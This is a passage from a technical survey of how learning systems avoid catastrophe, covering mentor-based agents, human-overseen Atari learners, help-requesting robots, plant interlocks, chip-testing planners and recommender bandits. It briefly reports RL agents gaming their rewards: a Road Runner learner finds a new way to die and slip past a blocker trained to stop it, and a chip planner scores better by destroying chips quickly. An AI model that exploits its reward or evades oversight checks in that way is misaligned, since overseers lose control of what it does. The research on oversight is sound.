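The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent this pessimistic will also avoid causing a harmless improvement unless the mentor has caused it first. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

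Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same situation, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long it takes. The comparison with the mentor also starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so protection from disaster along the way has to come from the safety theorem. The agent can be computed only for very simple sets of models, whereas the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues can at least run on small problems.

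### Four hours of watching Atari

Saunders and colleagues tested human oversight in 2017, before any of these theorems. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about four hours, so the learner didn't decide when to ask for help. The person replaced catastrophic moves with safe ones and gave the learner a penalty for trying them. A neural network, the *blocker*, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

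| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

In Pong, the same blocker also kept other learning programs out of the forbidden zone, including one trained to seek it out. But the blocker had to stay on permanently. Even after mastering the game, the learner still tried a forbidden move about once every 100 episodes because it kept forgetting the penalty.

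Road Runner was harder because a player can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could instead wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger there. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 deaths per frame. At that rate, a death within 10,000 frames is still more likely than not.

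They estimate the cost of oversight as

time per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed for training.

For Pong, the person's time came to 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per catastrophic attempt × 120 attempts, or about four and a half hours. The person collects examples quickly because an untrained learner makes many catastrophic attempts. A learner that already avoids most catastrophes might make one attempt in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

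### Teaching a system when to ask

Later experiments let the learner decide when it needs help, to save the person's time. The algorithm in *When to Ask for Help* learns to recognise states that it can't leave by itself, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. It then asks a person to reset the environment and label some of the states it has visited. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find that point by repeatedly halving the search, which takes only about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. In two simulated tasks with robot arms, the algorithm needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one for every 25,000 steps. But it asks for help only after it believes the damage is done, so it doesn't help if the person can't put the object back.

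Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, test whether a learner can ask for help in time when its surroundings change. The learner first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces unfamiliar versions of them, in which it can hand control to a simulated expert at any step and take it back later. Each step the expert takes reduces the learner's reward. The learner has never practised with the expert, so it has to judge from its own internal signals when it needs help. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently the best, and all performed well below a policy trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present. That policy shows what better timing could achieve, although a real learner couldn't train in the same way.

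Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested requests for help with real people in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the objects it had detected. In one session the robot never asked for help, in another it asked whenever it stopped moving or making progress, and in a third it used a learned rule. The rule was based on whether the robot was likely to recover alone and whether a person's help was likely to be useful.

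| Ten-minute session | Requests | Area explored | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | – | 569 m² | 52 |
| Fixed rule | 17.0 | 596 m² | 44 |
| Learned rule | 10.7 | 678 m² | 39 |

With the learned rule, 63% of requests led to an intervention and further progress, compared with 47% for the fixed rule. These results concern efficiency, since a stuck robot is not a catastrophe. The learned rule could be dangerous in a system that can cause a catastrophe, because the system may carry on alone when it should stop if it predicts that asking a person won't help.

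### Slow, tired or mistaken mentors

In the mathematical models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, the robot using the learned rule took an average of 11 seconds to resume effective exploration after a request. A car at 80 km/h travels about 240 metres in that time. A system that asks for help therefore still has the problem of finding a safe fallback to use while it waits. Saunders and colleagues note that human intervention isn't feasible for tasks that are inherently fast, and that slowing down other tasks may make learning too slow.

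People also ignore requests when there are too many, and they differ in skill. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a robot with the learned rule took 41 seconds to recover with help modelled on novices and 29 seconds with help modelled on experts. The theorems by Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor with a fixed policy, but people who are tired at the end of a night shift don't answer the same question the way they did at the beginning.

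Mistakes by the mentor affect each guarantee differently. Suppose each of a mentor's decisions carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. Over a million decisions, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero. Regret can't be larger than that chance, so even a learner that causes a catastrophe in the first hour has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

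Kosoy's learner treats anything the advisor might do as safe, so an advisor who sometimes makes a fatal choice can teach it to do the same. In Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor can cause an event that the agent would have avoided, such as a fatal error in treating a patient. The event then has a precedent, and the theorem no longer protects against a repetition.

### Asking before it is too late

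An overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to recognise them in time, which is harder when a catastrophe isn't locally avoidable. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never carry out a disastrous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise one. An experienced doctor may follow a safe routine without knowing every departure from it that could kill a patient.

This is an argument for asking mentors what they would do, instead of asking them to spot danger. A learner that copies the doctor's routine can avoid a fatal departure from it, even when neither would have noticed the danger. The learner has to ask before it departs from the routine, while the patient still seems well. Learners that ask when a situation is unfamiliar can do this, provided their measure of distance from past situations includes whatever makes the new one dangerous. If a hospital's system doesn't record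 an allergy, a patient who has it looks just like earlier patients who tolerated the drug, so nothing prompts the system to ask.

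## How is catastrophe handled in manufacturing and process control?

Control systems in factories and chemical plants often have to act before a person can answer, and engineers were building automatic protection into these plants long before anyone proposed learned controllers. An *interlock* is a device or program that shuts down equipment or blocks an action when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It works the same way whether a person, an ordinary controller or a learned one is in charge. How much protection a process needs depends on the consequences of its failures.

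| Decision | What the software chooses | Repairable failure | Irreparable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a chemical process | Temperatures, flows, valve positions | Product that misses its specification | A runaway reaction that bursts a vessel |
| Timing maintenance | When to stop a machine | Lost production | A breakdown that injures an operator |
| Testing chips | Voltage, current, temperature | An inconclusive test | A destroyed chip |
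| Moving parts with a robot | Grips and movements | A part in the wrong place | An injured worker |

Some cases fall in between, such as the bioreactor example in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). Each choice of feed rate affects how the cells grow from then on. A bad choice can ruin the batch for good, but the company can start another.

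### Processes in which every stage must succeed

Many products are made in stages, and a fault at any stage can ruin the product. If each of 20 stages succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed only 82% of the time. At 99.9% per stage, all 20 succeed 98% of the time.

*On Sequential Fault-Intolerant Process Planning* (Kaczmarczyk, Choo and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that isn't given these success rates in advance. In each round, it picks one of several actions at every stage, and its reward is 1 if all stages succeed and 0 otherwise. After a fault, it observes which stage failed, and the process restarts from the first stage. A fault therefore ruins one batch, which is not a catastrophe in the sense used here, although the stages' success probabilities multiply as survival probabilities do.

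A planner that gets 19 of 20 stages right earns nothing here, whereas it would earn 95% of the maximum if the reward were a sum over stages. The benefit of improving one stage also depends on the others. Raising a stage's success rate from 50% to 60% adds ten percentage points to the overall success rate if the other stages are perfect, but only one point if the others all succeed together 10% of the time.

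In this model the stages are independent, so the best action at each stage is the same under either objective. The best actions can differ between the objectives when stages share a limited resource, such as inspection time. For example, success rates of 100% and 50% at two stages have a higher sum than 74% at both (150% against 148%), but a lower product (50% against 55%).

If every action either always works or never does, a simple algorithm called UniformThenFixed is the best possible in the worst case. At each stage, it tries untested actions at random until one works, then always uses that one. With k actions at a stage, z of which fail, it makes on average

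z / (k + 1 − z)

failed attempts there. With five actions, this is 0.2 if one of them is bad and 2 if four are. In total, the expected number of lost batches is at most half the number of bad actions across all stages, and Kaczmarczyk and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer. If a process has 20 stages with four bad actions out of five at each, the planner loses about 40 batches before it has a working recipe.

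When actions succeed only some of the time, one success proves little. The planner could treat each complete recipe as one option in a bandit problem, but 20 stages with five actions each allow about 95 trillion recipes. An algorithm called StagedBandit instead runs a separate bandit algorithm at every stage, so it has only 100 success rates to learn. Its regret is at most of the order of the separate algorithms' regrets added together. The proof relies on the inequality

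(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ) − (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₘ) ≤ (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₘ − bₘ),

where the a's are the success rates of the best actions and the b's those of the chosen actions. For 20 stages at 99% instead of 99.9%, the left side is 16 percentage points and the right side is 18. With a standard optimistic algorithm at each stage, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

If engineers know that several stages have the same best action, the planner can learn faster by using one action for the whole group and recording only whether the product passed every stage. For example, suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time at the first stage and 60% at the second, while another succeeds 80% and 50% of the time. The gap is ten points at each stage, but the success rates over both stages are 54% and 40%, and a 14-point gap takes fewer trials to detect. Another version also groups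 the stages but records each stage's result separately.

Kaczmarczyk and colleagues compared these versions on simulated processes with 20 stages, five actions and 10,000 rounds. Both kinds of pooling led to much lower regret than StagedBandit. Recording one result for the group worked better when most success rates were high, and recording each stage's result worked better when the rates varied widely. But when the planner pooled stages with different best actions, its regret kept growing throughout the run.

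All these methods learn from lost batches, which is acceptable for a company that can discard a failed material and try again. It would not be acceptable where the wrong action at one stage can cause an explosion, because UniformThenFixed would identify that action by trying it.

### A planner that often destroys its chips

Chip makers also run accelerated life tests, in which they stress expendable chips with high voltage, current and temperature to find out how they age. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) presents a planner that adjusts the stress during the test, choosing among 288 combinations of settings at each step. The test measures a gradual shift in the voltage at which the transistors switch on, and it succeeds when the shift reaches 0.09 volts. The same stress wears out the chip's wiring and insulation.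 If either fails first, the chip is useless for further measurement, which the planner counts as a catastrophe.

A success earns 20,000 points and a catastrophe costs 2,000. If these were the only rewards and doing nothing scored zero, a test with catastrophe risk p would be worth running whenever

20,000 × (1 − p) − 2,000 × p > 0,

which holds for any risk below about 91%. For the planner to refuse risks above 1%, the penalty would have to be 1.98 million points.

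The full reward is less permissive because it also penalises damage at every step. The planner measures damage from 0 to 1, where 1 means failure, and a "barrier" penalty rises steeply once damage to the wiring or insulation passes 0.25. In the last 500 of 5,000 simulated tests, 54% succeeded and 46% ended in catastrophe. The rewards for success and catastrophe alone would give an average of about 9,900 points, but the actual average was 51, so the full reward was barely above zero at that catastrophe rate.

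The barrier is useful overall, since the catastrophe rate rose to 78% without it. But when success looks unlikely, the planner can score better by destroying the chip quickly than by failing slowly. Damage never heals in this model, so once the wiring has reached 0.9, the barrier subtracts about 330 points at every further step, while rewards for progress add at most about 80. After about eight such steps, the planner has lost as many points as it would have lost by destroying the chip at once.

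Elhagrasy and colleagues wanted success to dominate the final score without making catastrophe irrelevant. They report that weighting success ten times as heavily as catastrophe worked best in their trials. Lower ratios made the planner too cautious, and higher ones made it reckless. At ten to one, 46% of tests still ended in catastrophe, but the planner did better than the alternatives they tested. Choosing the stress at random destroyed the chip in 84% of tests, and keeping the stress fixed destroyed it in 78%.

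The planner searches by trying plans on the same simulated chip thousands of times, so these failures use computing time but no real parts. The best plan it found reached the target with damage at 0.56 for the wiring and 0.54 for the insulation. A laboratory would still need to know how closely a real chip matches the simulated one. When Elhagrasy and colleagues made the simulated chips 10% worse on the main ageing parameters, a search of 500 tests found no successful plan.

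The ratio is defensible for test parts because a broken test chip hurts nobody and the manufacturer can take another. But the manufacturer loses more than the price of the chip. The best plan has 119 steps of at least 50 hours each, so a chip that breaks near the end wastes about eight months or more of testing. Breakage may also bias the results. If fragile chips tend to break before the measurement is complete, the completed measurements come mostly from sturdier chips and make the product look more reliable than it is.

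### Limits that must hold at every moment

An operating plant needs much stricter limits. Bloor and colleagues distinguish *statistical safety*, where a limit holds on average, from *hard safety*, where it holds at every step, and they separate safety during training from safety afterwards. Chemical processes typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas most constrained learning methods offer statistical safety after training.

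A constrained MDP gives only a statistical guarantee because it limits the average constraint violation across runs, not the violation in the worst run. If a reactor may spend an average of 0.1 minutes per batch above its maximum temperature, a policy can let it spend ten minutes there in one batch out of 100, which may be long enough to burst the vessel. Bloor and colleagues add that a penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee that safety limits will always hold either.

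Several methods in their survey instead use a *backoff*, meaning the controller aims for a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 degrees, and errors in the temperature forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the controller aims no higher than 95.3 degrees, the temperature has a 99% chance of staying below 100 at any one step. For a 99% chance of staying below 100 throughout 100 independent steps, each step needs a chance of about 99.99%, so the controller can aim no higher than 92.6 degrees. The larger margin depends on errors so rare that engineers will have seen few of them, and a bell curve may underestimate how often they occur.

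Other methods check the limits when the controller acts. If engineers can write the limits as equations, a program can search the actions that satisfy them for the one with the highest learned value. Engineers can also use two controllers, a learned one that sets the production schedule and an older type, called *model predictive control*, that carries it out. The second controller uses a model of the plant to plan ahead and keep within the limits. The reliability of both methods depends on the accuracy of the equations or the model.

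Engineers can also leave the learner less to decide. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) say that many chemical processes still run on recipes written by hand and carried out by simple controllers. They use reinforcement learning only to adjust the numbers in the recipe and in those controllers. This takes much less data than learning a whole policy and handles limits better. An engineer can also read the result. If the learner changes "heat to 80 degrees" to "heat to 95 degrees", someone who knows the process can object before the plant runs it.

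Plant records are of limited help in checking a new policy. The basic method for estimating a policy's results from old data gives more weight to past runs in which the new policy would probably have made the same choices. But most industrial controllers always do the same thing in the same state. If the new policy would have done something else at any point in a recorded run, that run gets a weight of zero, so the data contain no information about the changes engineers most want to check. Bloor and colleagues conclude that these methods need more work before industry can rely on them. Engineers therefore have to test new policies in other ways, such as simulation and supervised trials.

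### Learned controllers in running plants

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, has used a learned controller at its Yokkaichi plant for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, described the project in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored the coverage, so both companies had an interest in a favourable account.

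The controller sets two valves on one distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS kept its conventional controllers where they already worked well.

The learner trained on a simulator that the team had built from plant data. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. It then took direct control within rule-based limits, with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active, so "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", in Sakura's words. Operators can switch it off at any time and return to conventional control.

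The first continuous run lasted 35 days, and Yokogawa (2022) announced it as a world first. ENEOS formally adopted the system after it had controlled the column for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). In that time, it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that it keeps the level within 5% of the target. During the first run, several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

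A staff member put the controller's reliability at 100%. Sakura reported no problems with the model in more than four years, a good record but a short one for judging rare events. If problems arise at random at a constant rate, four years without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one every 16 months. The record also reflects the model, limits and operators working together, and Sakura gave no figure for how often the limits constrained the model.

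Yokogawa (2025) describes a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run acid gas removal. They too trained on a simulator, and they work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases. Early results showed that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

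*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) describes a test on a Swiss particle accelerator in which learning took place on the real machine. A learned policy ran the accelerator for several hours overnight without triggering an interlock, but at one setting beam loss rose gradually during the night. An untriggered interlock shows only that no measurement crossed its limit, and a slow drift can continue for a long time before one does.

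Older controllers are also valuable because a learned one may fail when conditions change. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a racing drone that learned to beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it. A learned controller could fail similarly when a plant changes its equipment or raw material, and operators would then need an older controller to switch back to.

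Interlocks respond only to conditions that the plant's sensors measure, and like any fallback action, they have to work from the state the plant has already reached. For example, a shutdown that stops the pumps cooling a reactor could cause the damage it was meant to prevent. The two valves at Yokkaichi were a sensible place to start because operators already knew how to control them by hand.

### Robots and the severity of failures

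Robots that handle parts work closer to people, and published results often report only their success rate. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model for controlling robots, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. A humanoid robot used the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets from bulk bins and put them in the order the line needed, and it succeeded 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that this was a proof of concept and that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line.

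The figure shows that the robot can usually do the job, but a bracket in the wrong slot and a blow to a worker's head would each count as one failure. DeepMind also published a safety score of 99.5%, but that was for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, and measured its resistance to instructions designed to trick a robot into unsafe behaviour, not accidents during ordinary work.

Suppose a robot with a 96% success rate makes 1,000 attempts a day, and one failure in 10,000 injures someone. It fails 40 times a day and causes an injury about every 250 days. If engineers raise the success rate to 99% by improving its aim, it fails only 10 times a day. But if the injuries come from the speed of its arm, they remain as frequent as before, and they may become more frequent if the engineers also speed the robot up to keep up with the production line.

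A factory could learn more by counting failures separately for each type of consequence, such as misplaced parts, damaged equipment and contact with people. Even then, a short trial could not rule out the worst type. Showing with 95% confidence that injuries occur in fewer than one in 250,000 attempts would require the robot to make about 750,000 attempts without an injury, or just over two years of work at 1,000 attempts a day.

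## How is catastrophe handled in recommender systems and other online services?

*Recommender systems* are programs that choose which videos, articles or products a person sees. A bad recommendation rarely hurts anyone immediately, and an online service has no physical measurement, such as a bearing temperature, that could trigger an interlock. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang, 2022) observes that companies have adopted bandit algorithms most aggressively for recommendation, and describes the worst outcome there as "user annoyance". In medicine and defence, the worst outcomes are fatal. Annoyance is a fair description of most bad recommendations, but it leaves out harms that the service doesn't measure.

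### Whose loss the reward records

Recommenders usually learn from *engagement*, such as clicks or viewing time. This reward reflects harm to some people more than harm to others.

| Harm | Who bears it | What an engagement reward records |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves for good | The company | The user's future clicks, if the horizon is long enough |
| A recommendation contributes to a death or lasting injury | The user | At most the same lost clicks |
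| Publishers or audiences slowly change for the worse | The public | Nothing, or even a gain |

A company can usually replace a lost user, so a departure is rarely a catastrophe for the company, and it may not harm the user. But recommendations can also contribute to a catastrophe for the user. For example, a service might keep showing extreme diets to someone with an eating disorder because that person clicks on them. If the person dies, the log records only that they stopped clicking, as it would if they had left the service.

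Suppose a service has a million users who would each click another 200 times, and a new ranking raises clicks by 1%. The company gains about two million clicks and loses about 200 for each death the ranking causes. The new ranking would be worthwhile judged by clicks alone, even if it killed 9,900 people. A larger penalty for deaths would help only if the company could find out which deaths its recommendations had contributed to.

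The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives an example of slow harm. If a news recommender maximises clicks, editors may start to write clickbait. The learner's model treats the supply of articles as fixed, so the reward doesn't account for the harm from this change. The post proposes *Reward Reports*, documents that record what a system optimises, whom it affects and how both change after launch. Editors can go back to plainer headlines, but a company that doesn't look for such effects won't know when a change is needed.

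### Users who leave for good

Researchers have studied the company's loss in most detail because it fits easily into a bandit model. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen et al., 2022) treats departure as an absorbing state. Users arrive one after another, and the recommender picks a category of article for each. A user clicks with probability P and then stays for another recommendation. A user who doesn't click leaves for good with probability Λ. The recommender earns one point per click.

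If all users have the same tastes, the best policy always recommends the category with the highest value of

P / (Λ(1 − P)).

Suppose users click on sensational articles 50% of the time, but 40% of those who don't click leave. They click on plain articles 40% of the time, and 10% of those who don't click leave. Showing only sensational articles then brings in an average of 2.5 clicks before a user leaves, while showing only plain ones brings in 6.7. A recommender that maximized only the chance of the next click would still choose the sensational articles.

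The best policy can change along the way when users' tastes differ and the recommender doesn't know which type of user it faces. In one example from the paper, every user leaves after the first recommendation they don't click. The table gives the chance of a click for the two categories, here called "economics" and "sports".

| User type | Economics | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| X (40% of users) | 50% | 40% |
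| Y (60% of users) | 28% | 39% |

Sports is more likely to get a first click, at 39.4% against 36.8%. Each click on sports also makes it slightly more likely that the user is of type X. The best policy recommends sports until the seventh recommendation and economics from then on. By that point the probability of type X has risen only to 44%, and the switch lowers the chance of the next click from 39.4% to 37.6%. The switch is still worthwhile because type X users who see economics keep clicking for longer.

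In this example, about one user in 270 stays long enough to see a seventh recommendation, so the switch adds only about 17 clicks per million users compared with always recommending sports. But no policy that sticks to one category can match the best policy, so a learner restricted to such policies has regret that grows in proportion to the number of users.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that with two user types, two categories and immediate departure, the best policy never needs to switch categories more than once. Their learner therefore treats each possible switching point as an option in a bandit problem, and its regret over T users grows roughly as √T × ln T. This is possible because the learner can start again with each new user, whereas ruin in a survival bandit ends all further play. The learner may drive away some early users while finding out how to keep later ones.

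Later work assumes that the company knows the tastes of each type of user but not which type a new user is. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a broad range of cases, the best policy stops experimenting after a finite number of recommendations. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) assumes that a user who dislikes an item always leaves, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. Real users may put up with several bad recommendations.

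There is little evidence from real data. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe how to build semi-synthetic test problems from real datasets, but the rule for when users leave still comes from the model. A company would have to estimate that rule from its own records, where a user who has left for good can be hard to distinguish from one who is on holiday.

Even a perfect model of departures would not protect users. In the formula above, cutting Λ to a tenth multiplies a category's value by ten, whether users stay because they are satisfied or because they can't stop watching.

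### Caution that nobody asked for

Some bandit algorithms avoid risky options even though nobody designed them to. *Risk Aversion In Learning Algorithms and an Application To Recommendation Systems* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a choice between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both options average 0, so maximizing the average payoff gives no reason to prefer either.

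Haupt and Narayanan analyse *ε-greedy*, a simple and popular algorithm. In most rounds it picks the option with the best average so far, and in a small share ε of rounds it picks at random. They prove that if ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops experimenting, the probability of choosing the certain payoff approaches 1.

The bias arises because the algorithm learns about the gamble only by taking it. While the gamble's average is above zero, the algorithm takes it in nearly every round, and a run of losses soon pulls the average down. Even after a win on the first try, the total has only about an 8% chance of staying above zero through 100 tries. Once the average is below zero, the algorithm takes the gamble only in its random rounds. With ε at 1%, this happens about once in 200 rounds, so a low estimate can last much longer than a high one.

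The effect is much weaker in optimistic algorithms. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, UCB still chose the gamble about 46% of the time. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) proves that giving ε-greedy a large enough bonus for rarely tried options removes the bias altogether. Another correction gives more weight to payoffs from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose, but it can fail with more than two options.

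Companies don't publish the data behind their recommenders, so Haupt and Narayanan simulated a simple recommender in 2022. They found that the algorithm's caution can make consumers worse off and recommendations more alike. The 2026 version adds that the noise may come from measurement instead of the product. If a platform can measure more accurately how well its own brand suits customers than how well a rival's does, the algorithm will favour the platform's brand even when the two are equally good. A lender's algorithm could similarly turn down applicants from minorities whose credit histories vary more, even though they are just as likely to repay.

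This caution is a response to variation in past payoffs, so it can't protect against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an item earns 1 point each time the service shows it, but one time in 10,000 it causes a harm worth 20,000 points. It loses about 1 point per showing on average, so an item that always earns 0 is better. Until the first harm, however, the algorithm receives 1 point every time, just as it would from an item with a certain payoff. It therefore shows the item at almost every opportunity and becomes cautious only after the harm. If the reward counts only clicks, the algorithm may not become cautious even then.

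### Tuning queries without slowing them down

Designers can also build in caution, as Farsang and colleagues did for Scope, a very large data-processing system at Microsoft. When someone submits a query, Scope's optimiser decides how to run it, and a bandit algorithm can change the optimiser's settings. The best settings differ between queries, so the algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, which receives information about each case before choosing.

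The reward is the improvement over the default settings. A learner that maximises the average reward will accept some much slower queries in return for many slightly faster ones. Slow queries frustrate users, and engineers have to investigate them. In the team's experience, a policy that ignored both context and risk improved the average only marginally and slowed many queries down. Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang returned to the problem in *Mitigating Tail Catastrophe in Steered Database Query Optimization with Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (2023). The "catastrophe" in that title is a large but recoverable loss, since users can rerun a slow query with the default settings.

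An ordinary learner predicts the average result of each setting by minimising squared errors. Farsang and colleagues multiply the squared error by 1 − q when the result is worse than predicted, and by q when it is better. With q = 0.5, the best prediction is the average. With q = 0.2, squared errors count four times as much when the result is worse than predicted, which pulls the prediction towards the bad results. Statisticians call such a prediction an *expectile*. This approach doesn't work for CVaR, because no error function of this kind has CVaR alone as its best prediction.

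Suppose one setting makes a query 20% faster with probability 90% and 80% slower with probability 10%, while another always makes it 5% faster. The first setting has a higher average gain of 10%. With q = 0.2, however, its expectile is a slowdown of about 11%, so the learner prefers the second. The learner compares settings separately for each query, because a customer with a slow query doesn't benefit from another customer's fast one.

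The learner still has to explore. It chooses each setting other than the apparent best with probability

1 / (K + c × gap),

where K is the number of settings, the gap is how much worse the setting looks than the best one, and c controls how strongly the learner avoids settings that look worse. With four settings, c = 200 and gaps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4, the probabilities are 17%, 4% and 1%, which leaves 78% for the apparent best. The paper's limit on regret includes the losses from these experiments but, like most such guarantees, assumes that no single loss can be very large. The learner never completely stops trying settings that it expects to be bad, which is tolerable for slow queries.

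Farsang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator built from production data, not on live queries. Each query had between 2 and 22 possible settings. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 more than halved the average slowdown among queries that got slower and left the average gain almost unchanged. The worst query's slowdown may have shrunk by more or less than the average did.

They also simulated pricing and the stocking of rental bicycles. The table compares q = 0.5 with q = 0.2, using the midpoints of the reported ranges.

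| Simulation | Bad outcome | How often, q = 0.5 | How often, q = 0.2 | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, King County | No sale | 18% | 9% | −6% |
| Homes, Perth | No sale | 24% | 10% | −5% |
| Life insurance quotes | No sale | 17% | 0.07% | −12% |
| Bicycles, Chicago | Some left over | 80% | 50% | −42% |
| Bicycles, Washington | Some left over | 81% | 69% | −21% |
| Bicycles, London | Some left over | 71% | 43% | −26% |

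Farsang and colleagues conclude that reducing bad outcomes causes a proportionally small loss on average. That is true of the homes and the insurance quotes, but in Chicago and Washington profit fell by a larger proportion than the bad outcome did. The cautious learner had fewer bicycles left over because it supplied fewer. Riders who found no bicycle might consider that the bad outcome, but the reward reflects only the company's missed rental income.

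The method also gives limited weight to rare events. With q = 0.2, a failure counts for at most about four times its true probability, so a one-in-10,000 risk counts as at most about four in 10,000. A smaller q gives more weight to failures but weakens the guarantee. In the query simulator, some other value of q always did better than values below 0.0001.

### What companies let learners control

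Few published systems have moved from a simulator to live users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews the confirmed cases and finds that the learner consistently controls one narrow part of a system that already works well, that it learns from detailed logs, and that the company can usually measure its effect against the old version.

| Service | What the learner controls | Live result |
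|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Which videos go to a separate ranking program | 0.85% more viewing time |
| Taobao, new products | One of two scores in the ranking | 18% higher sales value for new products |
| Meta advertising | A couple of dozen numbers in an existing bidding rule | 0.16% to 0.17% better performance |
| DiDi ride-hailing | Estimates of where drivers will be needed, used by an existing matching program | About 0.5% to 2% better on several measures (earlier version) |
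| YouTube compression | One quality setting per video frame | 4% less data on part of live traffic |

Most of these gains are small because the old systems were already good. They can still be worth a lot of money, since each of Meta's two tests covered about 50 billion ad impressions.

According to Rawat, Meta doesn't let half-trained bidding policies run on live traffic, because even slightly bad bids can lose millions of dollars within hours. Instead, it added random noise, typically about 5%, to the bids of its existing rule for two weeks on a fraction of traffic. This lowered performance by about half a percent, a small loss that Meta accepted in order to explore, as a conservative bandit does. The learner then trained only on the logs, with a penalty that lowered its estimates for bids unlike those it had seen. Meta put only the improved numbers into the live rule.

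Some companies have also changed the reward to count harms it had left out. Facebook's system for deciding whether to send a notification subtracts a penalty for each one sent, which discourages it from flooding users. Alibaba found that automated bidders for different advertisers drove up each other's costs. A learned bidder raised purchases per unit of spending by 35% in a test with ten advertisers that didn't compete for the same keywords, but by only 6% among a thousand competing ones. When Alibaba rewarded each bidder partly for the results of all advertisers, the gain rose to 13%. This worked because Alibaba already recorded every advertiser's purchases, but a recommender's designers have no such record of their users' health.

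Rawat rules out live exploration where a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible and no guardrail would catch it. The confirmed deployments mostly follow this rule. Finance appears in the survey only in tests on historical data, and healthcare doesn't appear at all. The successes therefore come from tasks that companies could choose partly because mistakes were small and reversible, so they provide little evidence about how the same methods would handle a catastrophe.

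Whether recommendation belongs among those tasks depends on whose losses count. YouTube tested a policy that chose videos partly at random on 5% of traffic, and training on the resulting data increased viewing time by 0.07%. If the worst result is a bored viewer, the experiment risks little. But if some videos could contribute to grave harm for some viewers, a shield has to remove them before the learner chooses. Rawat notes that the published account of YouTube's learned recommender reports no explicit measures of safety, quality or diversity. YouTube may well have had such checks, but the reported gain in viewing time includes any extra minutes watched by people the videos were harming.

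## How can anyone tell that a policy avoids catastrophe?

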